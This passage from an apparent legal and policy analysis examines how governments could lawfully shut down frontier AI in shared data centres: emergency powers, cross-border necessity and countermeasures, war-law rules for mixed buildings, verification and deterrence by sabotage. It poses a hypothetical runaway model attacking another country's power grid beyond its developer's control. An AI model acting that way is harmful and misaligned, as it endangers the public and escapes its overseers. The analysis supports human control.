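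The British clause provided for political review instead. The minister had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The clause's court provisions applied only when officials stepped in themselves, for instance to close a building or turn off systems, because they suspected that an operator was breaking the rules. An operator that shut down as directed wouldn't have had the same express right to go to the High Court, though it could still have sought ordinary judicial review. In the Lords version, renumbering left these provisions referring to the wrong subsections.

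Compensation was limited in the same way. The High Court could award it when an operator or provider applied, but a payment company that lost its servers in the same building had no express right to apply. Compensating such bystanders would be fairer, since they did nothing to cause the danger. It would also give the government a financial reason to prefer a narrower shutdown, although it might make ministers hesitate when a broad one was necessary.

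The most serious objection to the British clause is that it lets officials cut off unrelated services. The two US bills largely avoid this by targeting developers and models, but they leave officials with fewer options if the developer can't or won't act. A law could keep the authority to shut down a whole building as a fallback and require the host to record in advance which critical services would lose power. Baroness Kidron proposed letting the regulator bring a data center under the bill because of its customers and its links to essential services, even if it is otherwise too small to qualify. This would help by covering some of the buildings where an indiscriminate shutdown would do the most harm.

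A required switch can also attract attackers. In the June debate, an MP said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Anyone who could forge a minister's order to a British data center might shut down the hospital systems inside it. The secure channels in clause 12 would reduce that danger, as would requiring the operator to call back a known number to confirm the order before shutting down a whole building. The call takes a few minutes, so the law could let operators skip it when a shutdown affects only the AI.

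## Whether separation would make cross-border emergency action lawful

The laws and bills described so far would let a government stop AI on its own territory or give orders to companies under its authority. But a dangerous model may be running in another country. Suppose a frontier model in a Norwegian data center is breaking into the computers that control Germany's power grid. International law governs whether Germany may stop it, and the design of the data center affects only part of the answer.

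As a rule, one state may not use its official powers on another's territory. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out six circumstances that excuse an otherwise unlawful act: consent, self-defense, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity (Arimatsu and Schmitt, *The Plea of Necessity*, 2021). Separating an AI cluster from a hospital's servers is not one of them, so it would not excuse a German breach of Norwegian sovereignty or make an unlawful use of force lawful. Separation can only help Germany meet the conditions attached to a legal ground it already has for acting in Norway.

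### Asking the host country

The simplest lawful course is for Germany to ask Norway to stop the model. Norway can then use its own powers or let German engineers help. Consent covers only what the host country agreed to. If Norway agrees to a two-day stop of one cluster, Germany can't use that agreement to keep the cluster off for a week or to cut off the whole building.

Granular controls make it easier for a state to consent to a shutdown. If Germany asks Norway to shut down an AI cluster, and the only switch would also take down a hospital group's records, the Norwegian minister will want strong evidence before agreeing. The minister risks much less by agreeing over the phone if the switch stops only the AI cluster and engineers can restart the cluster the same day. The minister still needs authority under Norwegian law to make the operator comply, since a promise to Germany doesn't create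 it.

Norway may also have its own duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state's obligation to protect life covers threats from AI, including systems that humans no longer control, and extends to people abroad when the threat comes from the state's territory. The paper relies partly on a finding by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that states can be responsible for significant damage to people in other countries. The court was discussing environmental harm, so applying its reasoning to AI goes beyond what it found. If the duty exists, a host whose data center has a suitable switch would struggle to explain why nobody used it.

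Germany could also ask the developer to stop the model. If an American developer stops the copies in Norway from California, no foreign government has acted in Norway. The US government could order the developer to stop them. Its order to Anthropic in June led to two models being withdrawn from every AWS region, without any official having to enter a foreign data center. Norway might resent losing a service this way, but it would have a much stronger complaint if German agents had broken into the data center. This approach fails if the developer has lost control of the model or if its government won't help.

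### Acting without consent: necessity

If Norway refuses or nobody there answers, Germany might plead necessity, which can excuse an unlawful act even if the affected state did nothing wrong. This matters for AI because a private company's runaway model usually isn't an act of the state where it runs. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, part of the NATO-linked cyber defense center's collection of national positions, records that Germany endorsed the plea for cyber operations in 2021. Germany said it could apply in some cases where the conditions for countermeasures or self-defense are not met.

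To plead necessity, Germany must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and its act must be the only way to protect that interest. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of Norway, of any other state to which Germany owes the obligation it is breaking, or of the international community as a whole. Germany also can't use the plea if it contributed substantially to the situation, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of this plea to justify abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, partly because Hungary had helped to bring about the situation.

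The design of a data center does not affect whether the peril is real. Arimatsu and Schmitt say the evidence must show that the threat is likely, not merely possible, though a state may act early if it would otherwise lose its last chance to act. An attack already under way on a power grid would probably meet this standard, but a disputed safety finding like the one behind the June order probably would not.

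Design does affect whether cross-border action is the only way to stop an attack. Germany can't choose an unlawful act over a lawful one just because the lawful one costs more or is less convenient. If Norway is willing and able to stop the attack, Germany can't plead necessity, even if Germany has better technology. A hall-level switch can enable a host country to stop an attack it otherwise couldn't. Better controls could therefore reduce the number of cases in which a foreign government may lawfully act alone.

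The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought the threatened state would have to accept a third country's offer of help if it was lawful and workable. A minority thought the state need only consider its own capabilities. On the majority's view, an offer from the United States to have the developer stop the model could rule out German action in Norway.

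Arimatsu and Schmitt also read the "only way" condition as requiring a state to choose the least harmful of the means that are about equally likely to work. Germany might therefore have to use a reliable hall switch instead of cutting off the whole building. It could probably reject an unreliable switch if a failed attempt would leave no time for a second. There is no agreed figure for how likely success must be, and Arimatsu and Schmitt suggest asking what a reasonable state would do in the same circumstances.

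Physical separation makes the most difference to the limit on harming other states, because that limit differs from ordinary proportionality. On Arimatsu and Schmitt's reading, the plea of necessity fails if the act would seriously impair an essential Norwegian interest, even if Germany faces much greater harm. Cutting power to a building could have that effect if the building holds hospital records and a payment system, but might not if it holds only AI. If Norway refuses to help, separation could therefore determine whether Germany has any excuse for acting.

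A building that runs only AI can still serve an essential interest. If Norwegian hospitals can't work without the model, stopping it might impair that interest however carefully Germany does it. A tested fallback would reduce the harm and so strengthen the legal case for a shutdown. If it is unclear whether the impairment would be serious, Arimatsu and Schmitt would decide against the state that wants to act.

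Even so, states could not invoke necessity routinely. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns that the plea is open to abuse, especially in cyberspace, where malicious activity is increasing and incidents can happen quickly. A government that could stop foreign AI precisely might be tempted to do so on weak evidence, but even a precise shutdown would not qualify as necessity if there were no peril.

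### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that one state takes in response to another state's breach of international law, to make that state comply. The model's attack on the German grid probably isn't Norway's act, but Norway might commit a breach of its own by ignoring a detailed warning that someone was using its territory to cause serious harm. Germany would normally have to call on Norway to comply before taking countermeasures, which couldn't involve force or begin before the breach.

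The response must also be commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. Separation makes this requirement easier to meet by reducing the harm the response causes. If the attack disrupted a few German power companies for some hours, stopping the AI cluster might be commensurate, but shutting down a hospital group and a payment system with it probably would not be. Countermeasures should also be reversible where possible, which favors an orderly power-off over wiping the machines.

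A mixed building also creates problems with third countries. If the building holds a Swedish agency's servers, Norway's breach doesn't excuse Germany for violating its obligations to Sweden. An AI-only building would hold fewer computers belonging to bystanders, though people in many countries might still use its models.

### Remote commands and force

The legal risk also depends on how Germany stops the model. States disagree about when a remote operation violates sovereignty. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, Britain has questioned whether sovereignty is a separate rule, while France would probably count repeated interruptions of its power supply as a violation, even without physical damage. A command that stopped one model and left everything else running would be less likely to count as a violation in states that judge by the scale of the effects, though it could still be one under stricter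 views.

Bombing the building would almost certainly be a use of force. The UN Charter prohibits force unless a state is defending itself against an armed attack or the Security Council has authorized it. The Tallinn experts disagreed on whether necessity might also justify force. Some thought it could not, because force would by definition harm an essential interest of the other state. The rest would allow it in limited circumstances, partly because a state might otherwise have no lawful response.

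Arimatsu and Schmitt say that permanently disabling a system may qualify as a use of force even if nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged. A command that permanently disabled every chip in a cluster would therefore carry more legal risk than one that stopped the chips for a day.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage can be an armed attack that justifies self-defense, and whether private actors can commit such an attack without a state's involvement. The United States and some other countries accept the use of force against private groups abroad if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. A host state with a working shutdown switch is clearly able, so the dispute under that test would be about whether it was willing.

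### What lawyers made of the March 2026 strikes

The law on shared data centers is most developed for war. The law of armed conflict governs each attack in a conflict between states, regardless of who started the fighting. It treats every object as either civilian or a military objective. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

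In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt (who also co-wrote the paper on necessity) apply that test to the strikes in the Gulf. They found no public evidence that any military was using the sites. If no military was using them or almost certain to use them, the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before attacking.

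Klonowska and Schmitt did not reach a final judgment on the Iranian strikes because few facts were public. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, called the strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt's caution seems better supported, since a lack of public evidence doesn't show what Iran knew. But Iran was obliged to have good information before it attacked.

A site can also become a target because of its expected future use. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), two law professors at the US Military Academy argue that this may apply to data centers with exceptional computing power even when no military is using them. They suggest that a contract for military use could be enough evidence. A stricter view, published in Just Security, is that the site itself must serve the military or be expected with certainty to do so, regardless of any contract with the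 provider. On the professors' view, a frontier AI campus could be a target almost from the day it opened, though an attack would still have to offer a definite advantage.

Backup copies complicate that last condition. The Lieber Institute analysis argues that a powerful computer may fail the test if the enemy has several alternatives. The Just Security and UNIDIR analyses argue that the advantage can be definite despite backups, though Just Security adds that backups make the advantage smaller, so it justifies less civilian harm. This matters for inference, because destroying one of many copies of a model may barely slow the military that uses it.

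### Two views of a mixed building

Suppose an army uses a frontier model to plan attacks, and the model runs in the same building as a hospital group's servers. The building is now a military objective. Lawyers disagree about how this affects the legal protection of the hospital's servers.

Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel the view that the whole building is a target, at least when an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest, and that damage to the civilian servers in it doesn't count separately. Others, most prominently the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), hold that damage to servers used only by civilians still counts. Under this view, the attacker has to ask whether that damage would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and whether a more precise method would work.

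Harm to patients counts under both views. If an attacker can foresee that losing the records will kill or injure people, it must include those deaths and injuries in its assessment. But it may not know that the building holds hospital records, which makes the harm harder to foresee.

Now suppose the hospital's servers are in a second building. On both views that building is a civilian object.

| Site | If the whole building is the target | If its civilian parts still count |
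|---|---|---|
| Hospital servers and military AI in one building | The attacker may ignore damage to the servers but must weigh foreseeable deaths and injuries | The attacker must also weigh damage to the servers and use a narrower method if one is feasible |
| Hospital servers in a second building | The attacker may not target the second building and must weigh any expected damage to it | The same |

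Separation therefore adds the most legal protection against states that take the first view. But it has to be physical and fairly wide. Just Security notes that a physical attack is unlikely to damage one server without affecting others in the building, especially if it starts a fire. A separate hall with its own breakers works well for an emergency power cut but would be poor protection against a missile, and even a second building might burn if it stood next to the first.

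### When a hospital loses service but nothing breaks

An attacker could instead disable the shared building with a cyber operation that leaves the machines intact. The law of war prohibits excessive civilian deaths, injuries and "damage to civilian objects", but it's unsettled whether loss of service counts as such damage.

Geiß and Lahmann (2012), in *Cyber Warfare*, give the example of a server that uses 10 percent of its capacity for military purposes and 90 percent for civilian ones. If an attacker disables the server without breaking it, a narrow reading of "damage" could leave the entire civilian loss out of the proportionality assessment. On that reading, wrecking one civilian car would count, but disconnecting millions of homes would count only if the loss of service foreseeably led to physical harm. Geiß and Lahmann argue that "damage" should include loss of function.

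Their reading better reflects what a hospital or payment company actually loses in a shutdown, but states have not agreed on it. Just Security says that mere inconvenience doesn't count, and that trouble reaching bank accounts in Dubai would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger. Separation would still protect the payment company, but much of the collateral disruption it prevents might not count when judging whether a wartime attack is lawful.

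### Does the law already require separation?

The rules above bind the attacker. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires each party to a conflict to protect civilians under its control from enemy attacks. To the maximum extent feasible, each party must try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the basic duty binds them as customary law.

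Article 58 gives only limited support for separating frontier AI from hospitals. It is about separating military objectives from civilians, so it doesn't cover a purely civilian AI cluster beside a hospital's servers, however dangerous the model might become. It also binds the warring parties but doesn't directly bind cloud companies. If an army rents computing in another country, both governments may have some control over where the army's work runs, and it's unclear how they should divide the duty.

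The duty also covers only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. Geiß and Lahmann concluded that Article 58 doesn't require states to separate military and civilian networks, because doing so would mean rebuilding much of the internet. Article 58 also assumes that military and civilian objects are distinct but too close together, while in cyberspace they are often the same object. Geiß and Lahmann also discuss "digital safe havens", civilian networks that both sides would agree not to use for war, but they doubt the agreement would last once an army's own networks began to fail.

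Their argument is less persuasive for AI data centers. A packet of military data may cross many civilian routers, but a large AI cluster is an identifiable group of machines in a known building. Separate military facilities also already exist. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions, in Iowa and Virginia, for the US Defense Department. South Korea built a dedicated military data center, and Just Security reports that when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. These examples show that some separation is feasible, at least for rich countries in peacetime.

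Moffet and Travers say that states already have a duty to physically separate military and civilian computing, and compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) recommends separating them as far as feasible, or otherwise keeping military data and models in strict compartments. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty to take precautions requires strict physical separation. UNIDIR's position best describes the present law, but Moffet and Travers make a good case that the law should require physical separation.

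International bodies have mostly encouraged separation without requiring it. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) asks states to identify and adopt measures such as physically or technically separating military from civilian infrastructure, to the extent feasible. Zhou, an ICRC legal adviser, lists such separation among the preparations to make in peacetime. An international Red Cross conference in 2024 called on warring parties to protect civilian infrastructure that serves several countries, according to extracts given by de Kerviler in *Protection of civilians against digital threats*. Those extracts include no duty to separate that infrastructure from military systems.

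Just Security suggests a less demanding option for armies that can't avoid commercial data centers, which is to stay out of those that hold critical civilian data, such as health and banking records, and share only with less essential tenants. Frontier AI hosts could follow the same rule without moving every customer.

Geiß and Lahmann read Article 58's duty to take "other necessary precautions" as also requiring states, as far as feasible, to provide backup ways of running essential services, such as power grids, that depend on computer networks. These backups would help whether an enemy or the country's own government had shut down the data center.

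### Proving what a building holds

Separation can't influence a foreign government's decision if the government doesn't know about it. Buzatu points out that cloud companies can move work between sites and that outsiders can't see what a particular site is running. Even the providers may not know. The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried they wouldn't be able to tell how Israel's military was using the company's cloud services.

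The legal rule for cases of doubt is also disputed. Just Security says the prevailing view is that an attacker must treat an object as civilian if its status is in doubt. Geiß and Lahmann say the treaty rule behind that presumption has not become customary law, so it may not bind countries that have not joined the treaty. They also doubt that the presumption would protect shared computer infrastructure. A hospital would therefore be safer if its government could show what the building contained.

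Governments could first declare which buildings hold frontier AI and which hold only other computing, then let inspectors check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes possible methods, including site inspections, security cameras, and satellite or aerial images. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities.

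Showing that a building has no frontier AI should be easier than showing what a large AI cluster is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding computers that couldn't support a large training run, then checking how the rest are being used. The first step would exclude a hospital's ordinary servers. But the second step checks for large training runs, so it could miss an army using a trained model to choose targets.

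*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests monitoring the link between an AI data center and the outside world. A device would timestamp all traffic and record a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matched the record. The aim is to reveal undeclared work without placing a monitor in every server. The method doesn't establish whether the declared work is safe or lawful, and checking records afterward may be too slow for an emergency.

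Declarations also carry a risk, because attackers could use a public list of AI buildings to choose targets. Governments could widely share the locations of protected facilities that host hospital systems and give details of AI sites only to inspectors, but a hostile government might still obtain those details.

### Would an isolated site invite attack?

Shutting down a building that houses only frontier AI does less harm to others, which justifies acting on weaker evidence in an emergency. A rival government that cared about civilian harm could use the same reasoning to justify attacking the building.

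In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want such attacks to remain possible. They argue that the major powers are already in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project, and expecting this should discourage the country from trying. They describe an escalation from spying and secret sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities.

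Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one wouldn't endanger a city. They also favor inspections, which could help rivals avoid hitting data centers that only serve consumers. These measures resemble separation and verification, but their purpose is to limit a possible attack. They even advise against fortifying data centers, because the standoff depends on both sides remaining vulnerable.

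*Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes the idea of a government project to build superintelligence, arguing that a compound in the US desert would be easy to see by satellite, vulnerable to a preemptive attack and certain to alarm China. A separated civilian AI campus would be just as visible and vulnerable, even if its owner had no plans for dominance. A remote site wouldn't protect a city if an attacker hit a power station that served both.

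*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the standoff would be stable. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes. The paper also argues that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites would eventually allow frontier AI to advance without large data centers. Attacking the large, isolated sites would then no longer stop the work.

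The case for this kind of sabotage is strategic and has little support in international law. Building a powerful model isn't in itself a breach that would justify countermeasures. To plead necessity, a government would have to show a grave and imminent peril and no other way to avert it, which would be difficult while a project was still being built. A missile strike would need a justification for using force. Isolating a site reduces the civilian harm that might otherwise deter an attack, but it doesn't provide any of these legal justifications.

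Keeping hospitals beside AI clusters would be a bad way to discourage attacks. The law of war forbids deliberately using civilians to shield military objectives, and the hospitals would be in danger if the deterrent failed, as it might against a government that disregards damage to civilian servers inside a target. It would be better to combine separation with inspections and a direct line between governments, so that a worried rival can ask for a shutdown before it considers an attack.

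### When a narrower option rules out a broad one

A precise control can also make some broad actions unlawful. If Germany could stop one cluster with about the same chance of success, it could no longer plead necessity for cutting off the whole Norwegian building. Just Security says that, under the ICRC's view, an attacker in war would have to disable specific servers by a cyber operation, or hit only the part of the building that holds military servers, if either was feasible and would achieve the same advantage.

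The option has to be available to the acting state. A breaker inside a guarded Norwegian building is no use to Germany if Norway refuses to open the building. A government at war can't count on the enemy to turn off its own military AI. The acting state also has to know about the option, or be able to find out in time. A host that wants to benefit from its hall switches should therefore tell other governments about them and explain how to request their use, but not how to operate them.

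Hosts have a reason to install narrow controls, because a building with a working switch is harder to justify destroying. But an acting government that wants fewer legal limits on its actions may avoid developing a precise way to stop foreign AI. The duty to take feasible precautions generally concerns the methods a military already has, and doesn't require it to acquire better ones. Countries that want narrow options to exist would have to require them through domestic law or agree on them by treaty, including who may ask for a shutdown and how quickly the host must answer.
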